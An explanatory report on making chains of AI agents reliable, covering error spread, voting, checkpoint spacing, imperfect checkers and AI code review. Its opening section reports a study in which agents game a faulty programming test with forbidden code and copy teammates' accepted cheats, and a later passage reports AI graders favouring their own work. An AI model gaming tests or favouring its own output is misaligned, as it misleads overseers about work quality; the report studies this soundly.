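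Errors can also spread because one agent copies another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating with forbidden code, but it could report the fault instead. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% cheated after seeing only honest work.

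Suppose the first of four workers cheats 7% of the time, and each later worker cheats 94% of the time if the previous worker cheated and 4% of the time if not. An engineer who tested each worker alone and found a 7% cheating rate would use the product rule to predict that 75% of chains are free of cheating, and would expect 28 cheats per 100 chains. In fact, 82% of chains would be free of cheating, but there would be 47 cheats per 100 chains, because one cheat usually leads to more. The last worker would cheat in 16% of chains instead of 7%.

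Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw one went on to cheat. A rejected circuit board cannot spoil the next one on the line, but an AI chain may need to hide rejected work from later workers as well as reject it. After seeing an accepted cheat, an agent that stayed in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time. A new agent that took over with only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen no cheat.

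How far cheating spreads depends on the model and the job. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. In networks of 256 agents using another model, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest, but no agent cheated on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how readily cheating spreads once it starts, not how often it would start in ordinary use.

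### Whether to split a job into steps

Splitting a job does not by itself make it more reliable. Suppose one worker has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour job. If the risk per minute is constant, a worker given a quarter of the job has an 84% chance of completing that quarter, and four such workers in a row have a 50% chance of completing the whole job. This result changes if the risk varies within a job and each new worker starts afresh.

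| Risk within a job | Chance that each quarter succeeds | Chance that all four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 74% | 30% |
| Stays constant | 84% | 50% |
| Rises (k = 1.5) | 92% | 71% |

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues from the case in the first row that dividing a long plan among several agents is always worse than having one agent try again, because every new agent starts at the high early failure rate. This holds only if the risk of failure falls as each job goes on, and Ruiqi Zhao disputes that reading of METR's data. The same uncertainty applies to the third row. Handoffs also lower the success rate in every row. If each of three handoffs garbles 2% of jobs, the 50% success rate falls to 47%.

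Splitting has clearer advantages when it lets the company check each part or keep earlier mistakes out of view. Zhao and colleagues tested this with chains of 16 mathematics problems, each needing the previous answer. GPT-6 Astra attempted 70 of these chains in several ways.

| Method | Final answer right | All 16 answers right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole chain | 65 | 64 | 1,311 |
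| Separate steps, each given the full history | 67 | 65 | 35,124 |
| Separate steps, each given only what it needs, with a check | 70 | 70 | 3,217 |

Splitting the chain while keeping the full history produced only one more chain with every answer right, and it used 27 times the input. The input grows so quickly because every step resends all the earlier ones. Providers can reduce the gap by storing text that a model has already processed, but the full history still used about three times as much input as sending only what each step needed.

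The best method differed from the single call by both splitting the work and checking it. The full-history result suggests that splitting alone did not cause the improvement. The gain was also only five chains in 70. If two equally good methods differed on five chains, there would be about a 6% chance that the same one would do better on all five.

The split method got five more chains right, but it used about 1,900 more input tokens per chain, or roughly 27,000 for each additional correct final answer, and needed many more calls. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer would waste a day's work. If one call already gets the job right 93% of the time and a person will review the result anyway, the single call may be the better choice.

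### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues propose a system that applies the factory arithmetic to AI almost unchanged. They start from the product rule, count errors in defects per million opportunities and aim for 3.4, the traditional Six Sigma target. To reach that target, the system uses a planner to divide the job into very small steps, has several models do each step separately, and keeps the most common answer.

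If each model is wrong 5% of the time, a vote among five is wrong only if at least three are. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵,

or about 0.12%. A chain of 100 steps would then succeed 89% of the time, compared with less than 1% without voting. With 13 voters, the formula gives about one error per million steps. Patel and colleagues report reaching 3.4 per million by adding voters, up to 13, when the first votes disagree.

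The headline improvement of 14,700 times comes from dividing an error rate of 5% by one of 3.4 per million. Confirming the lower rate by testing alone would take about 880,000 consecutive error-free steps.

The formula assumes that the models make mistakes independently. Patel and colleagues state this assumption and discuss the effect of relaxing it. They justify it by using different models and random settings, but these do not remove errors that come from the task itself. Suppose each model is wrong at 5% of steps, including 1% where a misleading specification leads every model to make the same mistake, and the other errors are independent. A vote among five models would then be wrong at 1.06% of steps, and a vote among 13 at 1.00%. Adding more voters could not bring the error rate below 1%, or 10,000 per million, and at that rate a chain of 100 steps would succeed only 37% of the time.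 Cai and colleagues make the general point that more samples reduce random error but leave shared error unchanged.

Voters at the same step also receive the same input. If an earlier vote accepts a wrong figure, all the later voters work from it, so you can't tell from their agreement whether the figure was right.

Voting can still work well when mistakes are scattered. In the arithmetic test by Zhao and colleagues, the most common of 15 answers was right at all 96 steps of six chains, even though some numbers were much harder than others. A 16-digit number can be wrong in many ways, so the wrong answers rarely match. But a yes-or-no judgement has only one wrong answer, and models that misread a contract may all misread it the same way. Before paying for more voters, a company can run its existing ones on a few hundred steps with known answers and count how often most of them make the same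 mistake.

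## Choosing where to check in a chain of AI workers

Suppose a company runs a chain of 16 AI steps and rolls back to the last accepted point whenever a check fails. With a single check at the end, one early mistake means repeating all 16 steps. With a check after every step, the company repeats only one step at a time but pays for at least 16 checks. Some interval in between is usually cheapest, and Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for it.

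### The checkpoint law

Let n be the number of steps in the chain, e the chance that a step goes wrong, k the number of steps between checks, and c the number of model calls each check takes. Assume the checker is perfect, steps fail independently, and an error never corrects itself.

A segment of k steps passes its check only if every step in it is right, which has probability (1 − e)^k. The average number of attempts is therefore 1/(1 − e)^k, as it is for a factory stage that repeats its work until the board passes. Each attempt costs k calls for the work and c for the check, and the chain has n/k segments. The average cost of the whole chain is

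T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)^(−k).

In the arithmetic chains that Zhao and colleagues tested, e was 4.9% and a check took 0.874 calls. With a check every four steps, a segment passes 81.8% of the time and needs 1.22 attempts on average. Each attempt takes 4.874 calls, so a segment takes about 5.96 calls and the four segments together take 23.8.

| Steps between checks | Chance that a segment passes | Average attempts per segment | Cost of the chain in calls |
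|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 1.05 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.4% | 1.11 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 81.8% | 1.22 | **23.8** |
| 8 | 66.9% | 1.49 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 44.8% | 2.23 | 37.7 |

Without any checks, the chain would use 16 calls, but only about 45% of chains would be right. Checking every four steps takes about 50% more calls and, if the checker is perfect, always gives a right answer. Checking every two steps takes only 7% more calls than the best plan, and checking every eight takes only 11% more, so rough estimates of e and c are good enough.

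A shorter formula gives nearly the same interval. When errors are rare and checks are cheap, the cost per step is about 1 + c/k + ek, plus a small constant. The term c/k is the price of the check spread over the steps it covers, and ek is the cost of repeated work. The first falls as k grows and the second rises, and their sum is lowest when they are equal, at

k ≈ √(c/e).

That gives 4.2 steps here, compared with 3.8 from the exact solution. A company should double the interval if checks become four times as expensive or if errors become a quarter as common.

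### Saving a long computation

The square root comes from large-scale computing, where engineers have to decide how often a long calculation should save its state in case the machine crashes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) restates J. W. Young's formula, which sets the time between saves at about √(2Cμ), where C is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between crashes. If a save takes five minutes and the machine crashes every 1,000 minutes on average, the calculation should save about every 100 minutes.

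The 2 is missing from the formula for AI chains because people notice a crash at once but don't notice a wrong step until the next check. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys half an interval's work, while a wrong step destroys all the work between two checks.

Computers also have silent errors, such as a flipped bit that corrupts data without stopping the machine. A saved copy may then already be wrong, so Aupy and colleagues put a verification immediately before the save. They also consider machines that take less time to save than to verify, and these can save several times between verifications. AI chains are usually like this, because storing a few pages of text takes almost no time. A company that keeps every intermediate version can search back through them after a failed check, and may have to redo only the last step or two.

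### Checks that cost more for longer work

The checkpoint law assumes that a check takes the same effort however many steps it covers. That is reasonable if the checker only has to look at a final number, but a reviewer who has to read every intermediate step needs more effort for a longer segment. Zhao and colleagues show that if the effort is strictly proportional to the segment's length, it is best to check after every step, because waiting longer puts more work at risk without reducing the total effort spent on checks.

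For example, suppose a check takes 0.2185 calls per step covered, so a check of four steps still takes 0.874 calls. Checking every four steps takes 23.8 calls, as before, but checking every step now takes only 20.5.

Many checks by AI models take a fixed amount of work, such as reading the instructions and the specification, plus some work for each step checked. If the fixed work is f and the work per step is v, the law still gives the best interval with c replaced by f/(1 + v). If a check takes 0.4 calls plus 0.2 per step, the company should check about every two or three steps.

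### Testing the law on new chains

Zhao and colleagues first tested the law with a perfect checker, a program, and counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls. Among the intervals they tried, those that used the fewest calls were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the law predicted. With each check counted as one call, they forecast 24.4 calls for checks every four steps and measured 24.2.

A second test compared whole policies, including no checks, voting, checking each step, and rollback. The researchers used calibration data to choose the policy that needed the fewest calls among those expected to fail in no more than 10% of chains. They chose rollback with a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and used an average of 25.2 calls, exactly as forecast, and no other policy met the target with fewer calls.

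This success depended on each step being simple arithmetic with known constants, which let a program combine four steps into a single formula and use it to check the result. The researchers did not count the program's work, and most tasks have no equivalent check. For example, nobody can combine four clauses of a contract into one and use it to check the result. The program's check may also have been slightly imperfect, since with a perfect check the law gives 23.8 calls and no failures.

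The law also uses a single error rate, although in these chains a step that had just failed was more likely than average to fail again. Zhao and colleagues show that if the chance of error stays between two limits, whatever has happened before, the number of calls stays between the law's values for those limits. With limits of 3% and 10%, checking every four steps would take between 22.0 and 29.7 calls. If the cause of a failure persists, there is no such upper limit. A worker that has misread its instructions may repeat a segment forever, so a company needs to cap the attempts and then send the job to someone else.

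### When errors become harder to find

In the arithmetic chains, a check can catch an error as easily after four steps as after one. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies a chain where this is not true. A researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. All four are AI models, and each of the last three sees only the previous worker's output.

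The experimenters planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions. They changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then checked every worker's output for these errors both with GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and with a program that compared the figures with reference values.

| Output checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
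|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the paper's example, a researcher reports a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing can spot that error. But after the analyst turns the figure into a growth rate and the writer turns the growth rate into a sentence about supply problems, a checker has to reverse the calculation to find the mistake. Both methods lost the most at the first handoff. The reviewer made little difference because it edited the text without transforming the figures.

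A second experiment compared three versions of the chain.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their early and late checks also differed in whether they could correct errors. The checks at the handoffs marked wrong figures and passed corrections to the next worker. The end check used the same kind of program but could not correct anything, so its 58.4% is practically the result of not checking at all. In the first experiment, a similar program still found 67.1% of the errors in the finished reports, so an end check that could send reports back for repair might have removed many of those errors.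 The comparison between handoff and end checks is good evidence for letting checks correct errors, but it can't separate that benefit from the benefit of checking early.

Singh and Pawar also forecast how many errors will survive by multiplying the escape rates of the checks. The three handoff checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted errors, so the forecast is 10.6%, but 23.1% passed all three. The second and third checks together caught only about 6% of the errors that the first had missed, whereas independent checks would have caught 57%. All three used the same matching method, so they probably tended to miss the same errors. Singh and Pawar compare their forecast with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final report, but that is a different quantity, because a writer can also remove a wrong figure by leaving it out.

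They recommend putting the first check right after the researcher and consider the last one too weak to be worth running. The 89.3% miss rate understates how well the last check worked, because it counts all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. Only about 85 wrong figures remained in the writer's output, and the check flagged about 37 errors, apparently more than two in five of those remaining.

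It is also unclear whether the first check would be enough alone. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, but 70.2% of the wrong figures appeared in the analyst's output. The share fell to 24.6% in the writer's output, after the second check. Nobody ran the chain with only the first check, so that is the obvious next experiment.

The design favours early checks because every planted error began with the researcher. A chain whose writer invents figures needs a check after the writer. The workers were also old models, GPT-4o mini in the first experiment and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the second. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong figure disappeared but the next worker did not insert the right one, which lowered the rated quality. Current models may follow such corrections more reliably, so the percentages are a poor guide to a chain built today. Detection declined because later workers never saw the filings,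 a cause that does not depend on the model.

A check at a handoff also has to test the right property. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system of programmed checks between agents, distinguishes a well-formed output from one that obeys the rules of the business. An AI worker handling insurance might pass on a neatly formatted claim with a payout above the contract's limit, and the next worker might write a convincing explanation of it. To catch this, a program has to compare the payout with the contract, not just confirm that the payout field contains a number.

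### Finding the steps that matter most

A company can find out where errors do the most harm by causing some on purpose. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built a system that plans its checks this way. They ran a workflow normally and recorded the final result. Then they damaged one step, by changing its instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output with a faulty one, and reran the steps after it. The average loss of accuracy in the final result shows how much an error at that step matters.

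In more than 15,000 runs on over 100 workflows, errors in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could repair them. Errors in the first step were the next most harmful, since a misread instruction affects everything after it. Errors in the middle steps did the least harm, except in steps that combined the outputs of several others. Sherlock places its checks in that order. With three checks, it puts one after the last step, one after the first, and one after the middle step with the most inputs.

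This seems to contradict Singh and Pawar, who ranked the first handoff well above the rest, but the two studies measured different things. Singh and Pawar measured how easily a checker could find an error that began at the start, while Ro and colleagues measured how much harm an error at each step would do. Neither measured how often each step goes wrong by itself. To estimate what a check would save, a company needs all three numbers for its own chain.

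*Sherlock*'s result for the last step also fits a theoretical model in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026). Workers in the model can check what they receive but may still make their own mistakes. Suppose each worker errs 5% of the time and catches 60% of inherited errors. Over a long chain, the share of wrong outputs settles at 8.1%. Catching 90% would lower it to 5.5%, and catching all of them to only 5%. If avoiding a wrong output is worth 100 calls, raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% is worth about 2.5 calls per step, and raising it from 90% to 100% is worth about half a call. The last worker's own errors reach the customer however well it checks its input, so its output needs a separate check.

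### Choosing a checker and running ahead

After choosing the steps to check, Sherlock chooses a checker for each. The options include having the model criticise its own answer, having a larger model criticise that answer, voting among several attempts, and letting models debate. A check could cost up to 53 times as much as the unchecked step and take up to 29 times as long. Expensive checkers were not always more accurate, and some made results worse.

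Sherlock scores each checker by its gain in accuracy minus λ times its cost, where λ is the weight given to cost. Suppose one checker adds eight points of accuracy for ten units of cost, and another adds six points for two units. The first scores higher when λ is 0.1 (7 against 5.8), but the second scores higher when λ is 0.5 (5 against 3). A small model learns to predict the highest-scoring checker from the wording of a task.

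To save time, Sherlock starts the next steps while a check is still running. If the checker leaves the output unchanged, that work is already done. If the checker revises it, the system discards whatever depended on the old version and redoes it from the new one. Starting early is attractive because, in many of the tests, 60% to 80% of outputs came back the same. If a checker leaves the output unchanged 70% of the time and the steps started early use three calls, the expected waste is 0.9 calls.

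Sherlock also has to decide whether a revision is important enough to justify rolling back and starting again. For ordinary text and tool use, it compares the wording of the two versions. For code and mathematics, it always rolls back after a revision. Changing one character there can change the answer, so none of the quick similarity measures was reliable.

Running ahead shortened the average job considerably on all three sets of test tasks.

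| Tasks | Reduction in time to finish the work | Reduction in time to finish work and checks |
|---|---|---|
| CoTCollection (following instructions) | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The slowest 1% of mathematics jobs gained only about 5%. Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no checking. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error, but Sherlock still costs more than leaving the work unchecked.

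The main worker in these tests was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A stronger worker would make fewer errors, so checking would probably improve accuracy less. But checkers would overturn its work less often, so running ahead of the checks would waste less work.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A short program can screen an AI worker's output before a model checks it, much as a factory can use a cheap camera to screen parts before an expensive electrical test. Afoud and Wu (2026) tried this order in a small pilot, described in *VReAct*. Their agent searched a set of paragraphs to answer questions that required four linked facts. Programs first checked that an answer existed, was of the right type and contained no tool error. In one version, a model then judged whether the evidence supported the answers that had passed.

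The agents without checks gave no answers in 20 runs, because they kept searching until they reached a limit on steps or tokens. With only the program checks, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The program checks, which make no model calls, rejected 24 outputs, and eight of those rejections led to a new answer that passed. The model judges rejected three outputs, and one of those rejections led to a new answer that passed.

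The pilot is too small to show how much the checks help. The ten runs covered only five questions, and the second attempt at each reproduced the first. The checked agents also had safeguards against repeating a search, and these, rather than the answer checks, might explain much of the improvement. The judges had fewer chances to correct anything because they ran in only one version and received only what the programs had passed.

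The judge rejected a placeholder answer that all the programs had accepted, and Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line program to catch the same fault. This suggests that a company can run an expensive judge while it develops a chain, write programs to catch the faults the judge finds repeatedly, and keep the judge for checks that programs can't do.

Programs can also check whether two steps fit together. In one failed run, the second step returned a person's name, but the third step needed a region. Each answer looked acceptable on its own. A program that compared the types at the handoff would have stopped the chain for free, but the pilot had none.

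Zhao and colleagues calculate the benefit of combining a slightly unreliable check with a perfect one that uses more calls. In their example, each step goes wrong 5% of the time, the unreliable check uses 0.2 calls, and the perfect check uses two. Running only the perfect check, every five steps, uses 1.81 calls per step. Running only the unreliable check, twice per step, uses 1.63 and leaves a small risk of failure. Running the unreliable check once per step makes errors rare enough that the perfect check can run every 51 steps. This combination uses 1.41 calls per step and leaves no errors.

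### Interrupting a person

If the checker is a person, each check also interrupts them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as planning a trip. Seven were unhappy about checking only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be no better than doing the job alone. People who found a wrong result usually read the record from the beginning, corrected the first error and had the agent redo the rest.

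The researchers used this pattern to build a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, jobs took 13.54% less time with the model's checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the model's checks. The researchers did not compare the model's checks with checks at every step or at regular intervals, so the result supports checking along the way but doesn't show that the model chose the best places.

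### Factory rules that carry over

The factory rule of inspecting work before a later operation hides it also applies to AI chains. The analyst's calculation hides a wrong figure much as a case hides a bad solder joint. Singh and Pawar extend the rule to shared memory, where a false statement can mislead every worker that later reads it, so the chain should check statements before storing them. Unlike a factory, a chain can also pass the original filing along with the report so that later checkers can compare the figures with it, though Singh and Pawar did not test this.

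The rule to inspect before a costly operation also applies to AI workers, with calls counted instead of money. In the software company's chain, suppose the specification is wrong 5% of the time and a wrong one wastes 40 calls of coding and testing. A perfect check of the specification is then worth up to two calls. If the company plans to have ten workers write code from the same specification, the check is worth up to 20.

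The company should run a check immediately before any action that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a customer's records, and wait for the result before proceeding. The checkpoint law depends on the company always being able to roll back, and Sherlock's method of running ahead depends on being able to discard the work. Neither is possible after such an action.

A compulsory check need not add many calls. Suppose the worker in the 16-step chain has to send a payment after step 6. The company can check after steps 3 and 6, then divide the remaining ten steps into segments of three, three and four. By the checkpoint law, this takes 24.0 calls, compared with 23.8 for checks every four steps.

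The rule to inspect before the bottleneck also applies to chains of AI workers, where the bottleneck is often a person. A company can start more copies of an AI worker in seconds, but hiring another lawyer to review contracts takes months. Quick checks just before the lawyer's review keep obviously bad drafts from taking up the lawyer's time.

### When exact checks cost almost nothing

In the 16-step chain, checking every step uses the fewest calls overall when a perfect check uses the equivalent of less than about 0.11 calls. If the check used none, the whole chain would use 16.8 calls, hardly more than doing the work once.

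Exact checks that use only a small fraction of a call also make unreliable workers useful. Suppose a worker gets 30% of its steps wrong and a perfect check uses the equivalent of 0.01 calls. Without checks, about one chain in 300 would succeed. With a check after every step and independent retries, every chain would succeed, using an average of 23.1 calls. That is slightly fewer than under the best plan for the worker that errs 4.9% of the time but needs checks equivalent to 0.874 calls each. With such small exact checks, a company may do better with a cheap worker that makes many attempts than with an expensive one that is usually right.

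Mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, come close to this case. An AI worker can submit a step, learn within seconds or minutes whether Lean accepts it, and try again if it doesn't. Because Lean rejects a faulty step wherever it occurs, nobody has to ration checks or guess which steps are riskiest.

Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean. If a worker mistranslated the problem, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A mathematician should therefore compare the Lean statement with the original problem before the AI begins the proof, because no later check in Lean will catch that mistake.

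## Counting the cost of checks and retries in AI chains

Few AI chains have a checker as cheap to run and as exact as Lean. An ordinary checker requires model calls and time, and it rejects some good work and misses some errors. Each rejection also leads to a retry, which adds to the cost. Counting only the checker's model calls therefore leaves out most of the total cost.

| Cost | How to measure it |
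|---|---|
| Model calls and tokens | Add up the tokens for every attempt and check, including rejected attempts |
| Delay | Time each job from start to acceptance, and look at the slowest jobs as well as the average |
| Human review time | Record the minutes a person spends on each output, including false alarms |
| Good work rejected | Give the checker outputs known to be good and count the rejections |
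| Damage done by corrections | Test outputs before and after correction, using tests the corrector has not seen |

Calls and checks are easier to compare in the same unit. Zhao and colleagues got their figure of 0.874 calls per check by comparing token counts. Yang and Zhu calculate delay by adding a fixed wait for the network and scheduling to the time the model takes to produce its reasoning and answer tokens. With a two-second wait, 2,400 reasoning tokens and 400 answer tokens at 100 tokens a second, a call takes 30 seconds. Most of that time goes into reasoning, so a checker that answers in one word can still be slow.

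### Retrying until an imperfect checker accepts

Suppose a worker repeats each step until a checker accepts the result. Let e be the chance that an attempt is wrong, m the checker's miss rate, r its false-reject rate, t the number of checks on each attempt and c the number of calls per check. The chain accepts an attempt only if it passes all t checks. Assume for now that attempts and checks are independent.

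An attempt is right and accepted with probability

a = (1 − e)(1 − r)^t,

and wrong and accepted with probability

b = e × m^t.

Each attempt ends the loop with probability a + b, so the average number of attempts is 1/(a + b), just as it is for a factory stage that repeats its work until the board passes. Of the accepted steps, a fraction a/(a + b) are correct. A chain of n steps therefore succeeds with probability (a/(a + b))^n and uses an average of n(1 + tc)/(a + b) calls.

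Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and a checker that misses 20% of errors, rejects 5% of correct results and costs half as much as a call. Of every 100 attempts at a step, 95 are right, and the checker accepts 90.25 of those and one of the five wrong ones. About 1.1% of accepted steps are therefore wrong, and the chance that all 100 steps in the chain are right is 33%.

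| Checks per step | Good attempts rejected | Accepted steps that are wrong | Chains that succeed | Average cost in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 0.6% | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.1% | 33% | 164 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.23% | 79% | 233 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.05% | 95% | 307 |

Each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is wrong by m/(1 − r), or about 0.21. A longer chain therefore needs only a few more checks per step. With 1,000 steps, four checks per step would give a 90% chance of success and five would give 98%.

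The right number of checks depends on what a wrong chain costs. If it costs less than about 170 calls, the company should not check. Two checks per step are cheapest between 170 and 460 calls, and three between 460 and about 2,150. One check per step is never cheapest in this example, because any cost high enough to justify the first check also justifies the second.

The company can save calls by running the checks one at a time and stopping at the first rejection, but that takes longer. Suppose a step takes 30 seconds and a check takes 15. With three checks run one at a time, the chain uses 293 calls and takes about 146 minutes. With all three run at once, it uses 307 calls and takes 92 minutes. Without checks, it would take 50 minutes.

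### A second checker with the same blind spots

The jump from 33% to 79% depends on the second check catching 80% of the errors that the first one missed. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors. The next table compares independent checks with two less favourable cases. In the first, every check misses the same tenth of all errors, and each misses enough of the rest at random to keep its overall miss rate at 20%. In the second, all the checks miss exactly the same errors. False rejects are independent in all three cases, and the number of calls hardly changes.

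| Checks per step | Success if checks are independent | Success if a tenth of errors are invisible | Success if all checks miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 79% | 52% | 31% |
| 3 | 95% | 54% | 30% |
| 4 | 99% | 52% | 28% |

Extra checks can make the chain worse because they reject more good attempts, and each retry gives the worker another chance to make an error that no checker can detect.

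Zhao and colleagues show that the law still holds for checks that depend on one another if the company measures a and b directly. It can run the whole set of checks on a few hundred attempts of known quality and count how many right attempts and how many wrong ones are accepted. Multiplying the miss rates of the separate checks would give the wrong answer.

### How accurate AI checkers are

Some of the best measurements come from *code review*, in which a person or model reads a proposed change to a program before it is used. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models the same 90 patches to review. AI agents had written the patches to fix bugs in Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own corrections to the labels.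 The reviewing models could read the code and run their own tests, and each worked at low, medium and high effort.

| Reviewer and effort | Miss rate | False-reject rate | Average price per review | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 | 22 seconds |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 | 49 seconds |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 | 17 seconds |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 | 30 seconds |
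| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 | 19 seconds |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 | 59 seconds |

These miss rates are much higher than the 20% in the example. Opus at medium effort missed 47% of wrong patches and rejected 6% of good ones. A checker with those rates, used once per step, would raise the success rate of the 100-step chain from 0.6% to only 7%. The patches had passed one set of tests, so the easy errors had already been caught. The figures are therefore a fair guide to a reviewer that works after a test suite, but are probably too pessimistic for one that works alone.

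The labels may also make them too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked, so some apparent misses could be correct decisions. That judgement also came from a model, and nobody has repeated it by hand.

The researchers had Opus review 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, and it gave the same verdict on all 20. With so few repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. Still, the result is much closer to the last column of the table of blind spots than to the first, so a company that pays the same model for a second review may just get the same verdict again.

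Extra effort was better value. Raising Opus from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch it caught, and raising it from medium to high cost $2.30. An engineer paid $60 an hour earns $2.30 in a little over two minutes, so even the second step looks cheap, although that figure is based on a difference of one patch. At low effort, Opus skipped its written reasoning in 18 of 90 reviews and accepted all 18 patches, six of which were wrong.

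AI reviewers also miss most defects in larger changes. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 real code changes, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best AI reviewers found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by its comments could easily mistake it for a good inspector. The defects were probably harder than average to see, because whoever approved the changes had missed them too. The models included GPT-5.2 and older or smaller ones, and newer models may do better.

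Having a model criticise and revise its own review helped in every comparison, by 3 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5.2 with this method found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium ones. A false-reject rate cannot be calculated from the study because every change contained a defect. Pereira and colleagues recommend using such reviewers to assist people, not to decide alone what goes into a program.

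Two other benchmarks use the F1 score, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), the best score was 19%. The researchers traced many false alarms to models misinterpreting the surrounding code, and 13% of a sample of false alarms to a lack of information about the project's own conventions. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests reviews that continue over several rounds of revision, and its best score is slightly above 55%. The two tasks are too different for the higher score to show progress.

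A checker may also favour its own work, and using a more capable model may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

Two different models may still miss the same errors, so a company that plans to use one to check the other should first count how many known errors both miss.

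### Whether repeated repairs keep working

The retry law assumes that every attempt is as good as the first, but successive repairs to code often get worse. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that most models' debugging ability decays roughly exponentially, falling by 60% to 80% within two or three attempts.

Suppose the first repair fixes 40% of faulty programs, and each later repair is 55% as likely to work as the one before. The first four attempts then have a 40%, 22%, 12% and 7% chance of success. Three attempts fix 59% of the programs, and even an unlimited number would fix only about 65%. If the chance had stayed at 40%, five attempts would have fixed 92%. If an attempt takes one call and a working program is worth ten calls, the factory's rule for rework says the company should stop after the third attempt, because the fourth has less than a 10% chance of success.

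The decline has two possible causes. The programs still broken after two repairs may be the hardest ones, or the record of failed attempts may mislead the model, as Sinha and colleagues found when models could see their own earlier errors. A company can test this by giving the leftover programs to a fresh copy of the worker that sees only the original task. If the fresh copy does much better, the company should discard the history after two or three failures, and if it doesn't, the company needs a stronger worker.

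A repair can also damage good work. In the example with one check per step, the checker rejects 4.75 good attempts for every four bad ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistakes. A mistaken rejection wastes a call if the worker starts again, but if the worker edits the existing program, it may break it. If the worker breaks one in ten of the good programs it is told to correct, and nobody checks the edited versions, the result depends on the worker's error rate. At 5%, the checker catches four faulty programs in every 100, and false alarms lead the worker to break about 0.5 good ones. At 0.5%, the checker catches only 0.4 and the worker still breaks about 0.5, so below some error rate, checking and correcting does more harm than good.

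Rushed corrections may be especially dangerous. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that hurried fixes for security flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. This second-hand account of private briefings is weak evidence of how often such damage happens, but it is a reason to test the whole program after a repair, not only the part that failed.

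### When people are the bottleneck

A company can add AI workers and checkers much faster than it can add people to approve their output. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects that started using the AI tool Cursor. In their first month with it, these projects added 281% more code than before, but the increase faded after two months. They also cite records from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per *pull request* (a proposed change to shared code) rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

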